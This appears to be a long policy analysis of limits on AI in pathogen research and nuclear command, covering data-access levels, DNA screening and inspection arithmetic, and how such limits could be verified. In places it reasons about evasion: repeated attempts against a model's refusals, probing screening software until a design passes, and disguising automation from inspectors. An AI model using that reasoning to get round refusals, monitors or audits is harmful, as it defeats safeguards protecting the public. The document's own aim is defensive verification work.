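Developers therefore set most of the limits on general chatbots themselves. The leading American companies forbid users to develop biological weapons, and they train their models to refuse requests for help. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes the additional measures in place by April 2026. Google DeepMind had formal capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic used real-time filters and restricted deployment in high-risk fields. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons.

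A 98% refusal rate offers less protection if a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, however. A company that monitors its users could also close the account long before the fiftieth attempt, so monitoring may matter more than the refusal rate.

These policies are also easy to change. A company can loosen them when a competitor does, or tighten them until vaccine researchers stop using the product, and outside the EU neither change is likely to be illegal.

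### Five cases

The table shows how the limits would apply in five situations if the data levels and access rules were law and the American policies covered everyone.

| Case | Data levels | Tool access | AI in high-containment laboratories | DNA screening | Ban on dangerous experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting flu strains | Approval for new data on immune evasion | Probably verified users only | Not affected | Applies only if someone orders DNA | Not affected until someone builds a variant |
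| Designing antibodies from viral sequences | Some new data at the highest level | Probably light checks | Not affected | Viral fragments may raise a flag | Allowed |
| Robot laboratory with harmless microbes | Open | Open | Not affected | Orders should pass | Allowed |
| AI agent planning level 4 work | Agent must stay inside the secure environment | Verified users only | Planning allowed, each experiment needs approval | Applies to each order | Depends on the experiment |
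| Outbreak emergency | Lifted for that pathogen | Faster checks | No exemption needed | No exemption needed | Faster review |

All the limits would still allow flu forecasting, but delays in getting data could make the forecasts useless. Experts convened by the World Health Organization choose vaccine strains twice a year, so a forecaster who waits four months for data may miss the meeting. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines because NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. For flu forecasting, a data rule without such deadlines would be worse than no rule.

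The limit conflicts most awkwardly with antibody design. Bloomfield and colleagues list measurements of how strongly antibodies bind to pandemic viruses among the data for level 4, their strictest. Scientists need those measurements to design treatments, but the same measurements can also show which changes would let a virus escape a treatment, so the limit has to depend on who is asking for them. CEPI, an international coalition that funds epidemic vaccines, plans to give different users different levels of access to its own AI tools.

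The robot laboratory is a useful test of whether a limit is too broad. None of the limits applies to it, rightly, but a broad ban on "autonomous laboratories" would have closed it for no benefit. Its operator should still check what remote customers ask the robots to handle, much as a DNA company checks orders.

A ban on AI control of biosafety level 4 work would not cover an AI agent that only plans the work, since people carry out every step. A review committee can judge the plan on its merits, whoever wrote it. But if the agent rewrites the plan each evening in response to the day's results, after two weeks the laboratory may be doing something the committee never reviewed. Approval should therefore lapse when the plan changes in any way that affects the risk.

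Emergency exemptions are most useful for data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The essay *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises COVID-19 as a test case. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on its vaccine sequence two days later. The US government did not declare a public health emergency until 31 January. An exemption that depended on that declaration would have come too late for Moderna's design work, but a genome alone would have been at level 1, where access might take a few minutes. Later measurements of how variants spread would have been at level 3 or 4, where the exemption would have mattered a great deal.

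The July policy allows a faster review, within 30 days, for research that a declared emergency makes necessary. An outbreak whose cases double every five days grows 64-fold in 30 days, so reviewers would need to be much quicker than the policy demands. A vaccine can justify that hurry. There is much less reason to exempt AI-run experiments or DNA orders, since approval and screening should both be quick for honest work. Data released under an exemption also can't be taken back when the outbreak ends, so each emergency would permanently open the kind of virus data that the levels were meant to protect.

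## Checking that a state keeps AI out of nuclear decisions

When a government promises to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear use, its rivals will probably never see the computers involved. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, found no simple way to verify such promises, even if every nuclear-armed state made them. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, doubts that states will agree on limits at all, because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". But verification only has to give one government enough evidence, short of certainty, to judge whether another is keeping its word. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what either side would gain by cheating.

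### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms control has mostly dealt with large objects. Satellites can photograph a missile silo during the months it takes to build, and an inspector can measure the missile inside. But software can't be seen from outside, so a command post that uses a trained model to judge warnings looks the same as one that doesn't. This is why the Future of Life Institute calls algorithms "invisible" and expects verification to be particularly difficult.

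Software is also easy to copy. A model with 70 billion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. A model that only classifies missile plumes could be thousands of times smaller. A missile cut up in front of inspectors is gone, but a state that deletes a model in front of them may have kept another copy. It can also reinstall the model after they leave. An update takes minutes, so the result of an inspection could be out of date the same day.

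Lin adds that AI is just another way of programming a computer, and nuclear forces use computers everywhere. He points out that even the autocomplete in an officer's word processor is AI. Inspectors would have to search for forbidden models among huge amounts of permitted software, and they might not recognise one when they found it. Engineers can turn a small trained model into a table of numbers or a list of if-then rules, which would look much like the older automation that most proposed limits allow.

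In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and industry use it. Wide use matters because inspections then expose many unrelated secrets. Among the 24 technologies they examined, states had agreed on limits for almost none that were both widely used and hard to separate into military and civilian uses, such as cyber weapons. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

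Nuclear launch equipment is unusual, however, because it sits in relatively few places and does little except launch missiles. Inspecting it would therefore reveal few secrets about tanks or factories. Vaynman and Volpe give a similar reason for states' willingness to let international inspectors into civilian nuclear plants. Launch centre inspections would still be difficult, because the few secrets there are among the most dangerous a state has.

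Baker (2023) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that with enough preparation, checking rules on AI would pose no worse problems than those states managed in nuclear arms control. But he is writing about training large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and a program that sorts radar signals might need only one ordinary computer. His optimism therefore doesn't apply to command posts, though his history of nuclear inspections helps show what might work there.

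### A person present or AI absent

It is much easier to prove that a person takes part in a launch than to prove that AI doesn't. A state could show visitors that the launch circuit stays open, so the missile can't fire, until two officers turn their keys. According to Lin, the leader's order passes through a chain of people before it reaches the weapons in every known command system, so the demonstration would mostly show what already exists. Wiring is also harder to change than a program, although a technician could fit a motor to turn the key switch.

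To prove that AI is absent, a state would have to let inspectors examine every computer that could influence a nuclear decision, including those in its intelligence agencies. If the inspectors missed a single machine, the proof would fail. No state could realistically allow such an inspection of its whole command system.

Visitors from a rival state can watch an officer turn a launch key, but they can't find out whether the president or a computer program initiated the order, or whether the president had read anything except an AI summary. Such a demonstration therefore helps verify that AI doesn't carry out launches, but it is almost useless for verifying limits on AI advice.

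### Doctrine, reports and exercises

The methods in the table run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What it can show | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What the government says it intends | Almost nothing secret |
| Reports and briefings | A specific account that intelligence agencies can test | Which tasks use AI |
| Observed exercises | That crews can do the job themselves | Procedures and timing |
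| Physical separation of launch links | That warning software can't send a launch order | Part of the network's layout |
| Inspection of launch centres | What equipment and software are there that day | Equipment, layout and weak points |
| Hardware or cryptographic proof | That one computer ran an approved program | Little in theory, but somebody has to install the device and review the program |

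Publishing a doctrine is easy for a state, so it is weak evidence that the state follows it. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls it a win that the American and Chinese accounts of the Biden–Xi meeting in 2024 contained the same sentence about human control, but wouldn't call it an agreement. A doctrine is more convincing when the state gives a selfish reason for it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical". He explained that the AI his forces were introducing, even for routine operations, still needed more study. That sounds sincere, but the reason will no longer apply if the technology improves.

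Two governments can also publish the same sentence and mean different things by it. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software in technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure from warning to force management. The Future of Life Institute suggests adding AI to the glossary of nuclear terms that the five nuclear-weapon States have prepared. This modest step would help, because the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds that the major nuclear-armed states still have no agreed definitions and are not holding active talks on putting the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

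Regular reports would give rivals more specific claims to check. Kimball wants military officials from the nuclear-armed states to report on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they reduce the risks. He also wants independent audits to check that they follow good practice. In a speech in July 2026, he proposed that they report to a standing group of government experts, which could also consider further limits. The Future of Life Institute would add national inspections, periodic technical meetings and a meeting of senior military leaders every two years. Many of these ideas are confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion without limiting any weapon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, has a chapter on such measures.

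Nuclear verification was also based on self-reporting. Baker writes that under several treaties, Washington and Moscow declared the number, types and locations of the weapons the treaties limited, and each side checked the other's declaration with satellites and inspectors. A rival could do little of this checking on a state's report about AI. An auditor from the same country could see the software, but the rival would see only the auditor's certificate.

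Requiring several people to sign a certificate makes it riskier to falsify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check a ban on advanced AI research, suggests statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions. If each had an independent 10% chance of refusing to sign a lie, the chance that at least one refused would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Officers in one chain of command are not independent, so the real figure for a nuclear force would be lower.

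Scher also recommends rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. The American securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But someone who reveals nuclear command software risks a treason charge, and contacting a foreign government would be harder from Russia or China than from the United States. During the Cold War, American negotiators similarly complained that their own country was easier to watch.

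During exercises, foreign observers could watch officers respond to a simulated warning by questioning the data, asking for another source and deciding to wait. This would show that people can do the work in the time available, but not that they would do it in a war. Outsiders would also have reason to suspect automation if a command regularly answered complex warnings faster than a person could read them, although the state could hide the automation by programming a delay.

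Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is too hard to inspect. They admit that this means responding only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for drones but not for a nuclear launch, so observers would have to watch earlier behaviour, such as exercises and alerts. Su and colleagues point to two Soviet–American agreements as models for rules of conduct, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities.

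They also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI. A hotline lets a government explain a malfunction before its rival assumes the worst, though it can't show whether a state has kept a promise. Such a hotline might be most useful between India and Pakistan.

### Separating warning from launch

Physical separation avoids much of the problem of inspecting software. The Future of Life Institute wants an air gap, meaning no electronic connection, between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. An inspector who confirmed the gap wouldn't need to know which programs ran on those systems, because none of them could send a launch order. The inspector would check cables and transmitters, which take longer to change than code.

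Missile crews need to receive orders, so no state can disconnect its launch centres from everything. It could instead put the gap between the computers that assess an attack and the equipment that sends the order, so that a person has to carry the decision across. Checking this would reveal part of the network's layout, including the equipment an enemy would most like to destroy, but much less than searching every computer would.

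Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks", which would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation until a human approved it. A rival could more easily trust a switch that physically interrupts a circuit, which is fairly easy to inspect, than software, which the next update could remove. There is some precedent for sharing the technology. Su and colleagues mention past cooperation among nuclear-armed states on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. One state could describe a good switch to another without seeing where the other installed it.

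An air gap stops a program from launching missiles, but it doesn't stop an officer from reading the program's mistaken conclusion aloud. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack of 1979 for a real one, since a realistic simulation contains the same data a real attack would produce.

### Inspecting 5 launch centres out of 45

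Suppose a state has 45 launch centres, and a treaty lets foreign inspectors choose five at random each year. If one centre breaks the rule, the chance that the inspectors pick it is 5 ÷ 45, or 11%. If ten centres break the rule, the chance of picking at least one is much better:

1 − (35/45 × 34/44 × 33/43 × 32/42 × 31/41) ≈ 73%.

Each fraction is the chance that the next centre picked is one of the 35 that obey. If only one centre were in violation, the inspectors would need to visit 43 of the 45 to have a 95% chance of picking it.

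These figures are correct only if inspectors recognise forbidden software whenever they are in the same room as it. Inspectors would almost always recognise a missile, but they might have only a one in two chance of recognising the software, or one in five if the operators have disguised it.

| Centres that break the rule | Inspectors always recognise it | They recognise it half the time | They recognise it one time in five |
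|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 73% | 45% | 20% |
| All 45 | 100% | 97% | 67% |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because armed forces tend to install the same equipment everywhere. If a state automated all its launch centres, five visits would be plenty, and success would depend almost entirely on whether the inspectors could recognise the automation. Extra visits help most when violations are rare. If only one centre were automated and inspectors could always recognise it, they would have a 69% chance of visiting it at some point in ten years (1 − (40/45)¹⁰).

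But all of this assumes that the software is still there when the inspectors arrive. A state could replace a hard drive on a day's notice, though it couldn't hide a silo that quickly. Permanent inspectors would make the replacement harder, and Scher notes that the US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. However, the United States seems very unlikely to accept permanent Russian inspectors in its launch centres.

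Inspectors can also wrongly report ordinary automation as AI. If they did so at 5% of compliant centres, a state that obeyed the rule would still face a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one false accusation in each round of five visits. A few such accusations could destroy the agreement.

The more basic problem is that launch centres may be the wrong places to inspect. A program that decides to launch would more likely run at a headquarters, which would then send the crews a normal-looking order. All 45 centres could pass inspection while this was happening. International nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake when they concentrated on declared facilities. Baker reports that they repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite inspections. States could allow inspections of undeclared sites, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets members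 demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, though according to Scher, none has ever done so.

### Proving which program runs

In principle, a computer can prove which program it is running without revealing anything else. Two rival states agree on an approved program and calculate its fingerprint, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single line. A protected chip in one state's launch computer calculates the fingerprint of whatever program starts up and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract. The other state compares this fingerprint with the agreed one. If they match, that computer started the approved program.

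Someone must still check that the approved program contains no forbidden AI. Scher describes a partial solution for AI companies, in which an AI system reads the code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. Each side would have to trust the reviewing system, which the other might try to fool. They would also have to agree on who makes the protected chip. The Pentagon won't put a Chinese chip in a launch computer, and China would have little reason to trust one made by the Pentagon. Even a perfect chip would not show whether an unregistered computer nearby was running AI.

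The technology for checking this isn't ready. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring the chips in large AI data centres. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms. The operator of a commercial data centre might accept that, but a military would almost certainly not allow it in a nuclear command post.

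### Transparency and vulnerability

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse inspections even when they have no violations to hide. Inspections must reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but they can also expose weaknesses that make an attack easier. If any inspection good enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible.

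Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly at his palaces and at the security office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of banned weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A state that refused to open its nuclear command posts could easily create the same false impression.

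The trade-off is probably worse for nuclear command than for almost anything else. An inspector who learned where the backup transmitters were, how crews checked an order or how long each step took would know how to stop a retaliatory strike. A monitoring device attached to a launch computer could also give hackers a way in. Inspections could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war, because a government that feared that a rival could paralyse its command might plan to launch earlier in a crisis.

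Warhead inspection offers a partial solution, because inspectors can sometimes get a yes-or-no answer without seeing secret details. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, then realised that the United States couldn't accept them either. The 1987 treaty allowed much more limited inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, a sensor at one Soviet missile factory could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device used under the treaty, which measured the neutrons coming out of a missile to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two looked alike from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads.

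Physicists have since designed neutron tests that would reveal only whether a warhead matches a trusted example. The nearest equivalent for software is comparing fingerprints of programs, but this is weaker. Software has no counterpart to the neutrons a warhead emits regardless of its owner's wishes, and it can be changed after an inspection. Examining the internals of a trained model wouldn't settle the matter either, since Fujimoto and Benz doubt that experts everywhere would yet accept the evidence. The neutron test is therefore a better model for checking a physical switch, where inspectors need to establish only whether the circuit is open or closed.

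A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which gives any nuclear-armed state a good reason to refuse.

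### Limits that states want for their own safety

Some agreements work with no inspections at all. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in full view, so spies and newspapers were enough. The first Soviet–American limits on long-range missiles relied on satellites. Coe and Vaynman give a condition for such agreements. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a state will comply without inspections if

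[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival's spies detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total the agreement saves the two sides, which is the most a state can gain by complying. G is what the state would gain from the new weapon, compared with its position if the agreement collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 100, G is 200, k is 1, λ is 10% and τ is 15%, the left side is 23.5 and the right side is 19, so the state complies.

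This calculation assumes that everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it works. That is reasonable for a weapon meant to frighten a rival, including an automatic retaliation system, which deters nobody if it is secret. But an AI adviser in a command post could stay secret for years. If success no longer led to discovery, the left side would fall to about 13.5, and the state would cheat. For well-hidden software, τ would also be close to zero, and a state would have almost no reason to comply unless it had nothing to gain by cheating.

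This may be the case for the decision to launch. A government that let a machine make that decision would endanger itself first, because a false alarm could bring retaliation on its own cities. It would also gain little if its submarines could already retaliate. If G is zero or negative, the condition holds without verification. Lin, who is very doubtful about inspections, recommends that states reduce the danger by limiting themselves, starting with uses of AI that have low stakes, allow time for human review and can be isolated if they fail.

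Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside as uninteresting, because a state that gains nothing from a weapon won't build it and no deal is needed. But a deal may still be useful here, because a government may refrain only as long as it believes its rival does, and could automate its own forces if it heard a rumour that the other side had done so. Doctrine, regular reports and a demonstration of the launch switch wouldn't expose a determined cheat, but they could make such rumours less convincing. A written rule also gives officers grounds to object if a later government changes its mind. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals who have relied on informal understandings sometimes turn them into lightly monitored agreements when political change makes the future uncertain.

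Light monitoring can also be strengthened over time. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

The argument from self-interest doesn't extend to AI that interprets warnings or recommends options. American commanders openly want it, so they believe they have a lot to gain, and a rival would have almost no chance of detecting it. An international ban on such advice would depend on trust that these governments don't have in each other. National audits are more realistic, because a state's own inspectors are not a foreign threat and can therefore see everything.

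## Checking that AI is kept away from dangerous pathogen work

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans weapons made from germs and toxins, came into force in 1975 and has no inspectors. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Guterres pointed out in December 2026 that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance. An international check on AI in pathogen work would therefore have almost nothing to build on. National regulators are better placed because they could examine the records that AI developers, laboratories and DNA suppliers keep.

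### A treaty without inspectors

BWC members promise not to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread these agents and toxins. The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers a virus that an AI model designed.

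Whether a biological agent is illegal depends mostly on why someone has it. An army may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs, and the bacteria look the same in both cases. The same equipment can also make a medicine or a weapon. For this reason, some specialists increasingly think that true verification may be impossible, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). AI makes verification harder. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that the "weapon" may now be a workflow of data, design tools, DNA synthesis and repeated experiments, with no single object to find.

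A narrow limit on AI could be easier to check than the treaty. If a named scientist must approve each experiment that an AI agent proposes, an inspector only has to look for the approvals, not guess the laboratory's intentions.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections partly because the Soviet Union would not accept them. The United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military value, agreed to a treaty it could not verify. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

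The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the deaths at more than 100, while scientists who investigated in the 1990s identified at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, but Vladimir Putin's government has gone back to denying that the programme existed.

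Other governments learned about the programme mainly from the accident and from defectors, one of whom reached Britain in 1989. In 1991 American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, but their hosts offered innocent explanations, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to such visits. A secret effort to design pathogens by computer would, in its early stages, leave even less for visitors to see.

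In the 1990s BWC members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) says this refusal ended the talks because they required consensus, although a number of delegates wanted to continue. The visits of 1991 lend some support to the objection that the protocol would not catch cheats. But a cheat who has to declare sites and receive visitors must keep up a more elaborate lie, which more people could give away.

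### The Geneva working group

BWC members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate, included in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), allows for "possible legally-binding measures". Verification is one of the group's seven topics, and any member can block a decision.

The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, when delegates had agreed on about half of the text. In February they disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding or voluntary ones could also be useful, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August they had accepted 93.5% of the text, at least informally. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing.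 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls among the most contested remaining subjects. Some members want easier access to biological technology for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

Inspections are further off than that percentage suggests, because the draft would only create another group to discuss verification. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the August session, a compromise list of topics for the new group follows the treaty's first article: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. AI would more naturally come up in a second proposed body, which would review advances in science.

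The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that a review conference could adopt it in 2027. In August the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports the chair's concern that, even with agreement, some decisions might not take effect until the following conference, in 2032, unless members find a way to act on them in 2027.

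NTI has suggested a less ambitious option, an international assessment of how well each country carries out the treaty. Its model is the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies. The assessment could show whether a government has laws on AI and pathogens and enough officials to enforce them, but it would probably not uncover a secret laboratory.

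### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an American-led campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the US government had resisted verification proposals since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

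Very little followed, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) recounts. The passage on biological weapons took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House released no plan. In October the United States (2025) broadened the offer to "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools". In December officials from four American departments held a lunchtime event in Geneva, and their flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first question.

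The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their BWC reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph, and did not connect it with AI. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped questions about how to show that such a system worked and maintain confidence in it. In August 2026 the American delegation was questioning the words "legally-binding" in the working group's draft on verification. The administration does not appear to have published a design for the system.

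The smaller uses could still be worthwhile. Fluegel suggests searching public information for hints of secret programmes, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* also identifies uses that fit within the treaty and deserve testing. AI could compare a country's report with its scientists' publications and find a laboratory that the report leaves out. But a government with a secret weapons programme would keep it out of the publications too, and AI can't show what is inside a building if the owner refuses entry.

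### What existing records could reveal

A government that makes companies and laboratories share evidence can get five kinds without a new treaty. The most direct is a model audit, in which an auditor gives a model dangerous requests, with its safeguards on and off, to see what it can do. If 300 requests produce no dangerous answer, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would produce one (3 ÷ 300).

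That result holds only for the version the auditor tested. If the developer publishes the model, users can retrain it, as researchers did when they trained Evo 2 on the virus data its developers had left out. An auditor should therefore try retraining an open model before judging it safe. Herzog and colleagues note that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments do. They want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide which new abilities need scrutiny, which would help auditors choose what to test. Auditors can catch a company that breaks a capability limit, but they can't identify a malicious user, and no state would submit a secret model to them.

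Training-data records could show whether a developer used restricted pathogen data, but they are easy to falsify because the restricted part may be tiny. A hundred viral genomes of 30,000 letters each come to 3 million letters, while Evo 2 trained on about 9 trillion, so an auditor would be looking for one letter in every 3 million. Auditors could also test the model. A design tool trained without viral data should do badly on tests about viruses, so an unexpectedly good score would be a reason to investigate. If governments restricted the data at source, auditors could compare the developer's records with the data provider's list of downloads.

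Access logs are better for finding individual users. The five cases that Anthropic linked to state actors suggest that logs can also expose people in a state programme who use a commercial tool, perhaps because it is better than their own. But a log shows what someone asked for, not why, and a tool that runs on the user's own computer doesn't have to send logs to anyone. Drug companies also have good reason to keep unpatented designs private, so the developer could search the logs itself and pass on only suspicious cases, with occasional audits to check that it does.

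Laboratory robots, sequencing machines and benchtop DNA printers can record what they did and when. If the law required approval for every experiment an AI agent starts, an auditor could match the runs against the approvals. A laboratory with 200 runs and 198 approvals would have to explain the other two. The laboratory could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, like the program fingerprints proposed for launch computers, so that later changes to the log would be obvious. These checks would expose a careless operator or an employee who skipped the approval. They would not expose someone who did the work by hand, and a state that runs its own laboratories could invent the logs from the start.

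DNA orders can reveal a rogue user who tries to turn a computer design into physical material. Regulators can also test suppliers by placing fake dangerous orders and seeing who fills them. If a supplier fills 10% of dangerous orders, 20 test orders would have an 88% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9²⁰).

| Evidence | Company that breaks the rule | Rogue user | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model audit | Likely to catch it, if the auditor gets full access | No | No |
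| Training-data records | May catch it, especially alongside tests of the model | No | No |
| Design-tool logs | Show whether it checks its users | Good for hosted tools, useless for downloaded ones | Occasionally, if its scientists use commercial tools |
| Laboratory equipment logs | Good, if the company can't alter them | Catch some insiders | Only if inspectors get in and the logs are genuine |
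| DNA orders | Test orders expose careless suppliers | Good, if every supplier screens | Rarely, since a state can make its own DNA |

When a state does secret pathogen work entirely in its own buildings, informants are still the best hope of finding out, as they were with the Soviet Union. Governments that want to know whether AI is being used in such work should therefore protect scientists who report it.

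### A million DNA orders

Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders in a year and that ten of them are dangerous. Their software catches 99% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The alarms would then be:

- real: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
- false: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Reviewing all 10,000 alarms at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. A whole industry could staff that. The greater danger is that reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of harmless orders will dismiss a dangerous one out of habit.

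Customer checks help because most people who order worrying sequences have a good reason. Suppose that after each alarm the supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and what the DNA is for, and that this clears 99% of the honest customers but also, by mistake, one in ten of the dangerous ones. About 100 false alarms remain alongside 8.9 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 12 is now real.

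The improvement depends on dangerous customers looking different from honest ones. If five of the ten hold real jobs at respected laboratories, the customer check will clear them.

| Check | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are real | Dangerous orders that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence only | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Sequence, then customer | 8.9 | 100 | 1 in 12 | 1.1 |
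| The same, but five dangerous customers have genuine posts | 4.5 | 100 | 1 in 23 | 5.5 |

The last column assumes that reviewers recognise every real alarm left for them to review, which is optimistic in the first row. Even so, a supplier should use the customer check to sort alarms, not to dismiss them. It could thoroughly investigate the hundred or so suspicious customers and phone the laboratory's safety officer before shipping to the rest. An insider would then have to deceive a colleague as well as get past the software.

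Nobody knows how many DNA orders are dangerous. If one in a million were, only one alarm in 10,000 would be real before the supplier checked the customers. But a supplier can tolerate far more false alarms than a missile-warning crew, because it can hold an order for two days and apologise to the customer.

The arithmetic also leaves out orders split among several suppliers, which only a shared record would reveal. Records are also useful after an attack, because they can help trace it to whoever was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats this tracing, called attribution, as a form of deterrence.

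### Using AI to check AI

To recognise a harmful protein that AI has rewritten, screening software would have to predict what the protein does. It would need training data on which proteins and mutations cause harm, which are among the data Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict. Banning all AI from using such data would make the screening worse.

Software that detects dangerous designs can also help someone create them. An attacker with unlimited access could submit dangerous designs until one passed. If each had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 would pass is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). States could do something similar on a larger scale. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a model of what biological surveillance can detect would also help a government evade it.

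The Asilomar Principles include conditions for using AI in verification. Berke and colleagues want the AI to meet existing standards for objectivity, accuracy, explaining its conclusions and documenting the sources of its data. People must remain accountable for the final judgment. The system must not disclose sensitive biological information, and its operators must protect the models so that cheats can't use them to avoid detection.

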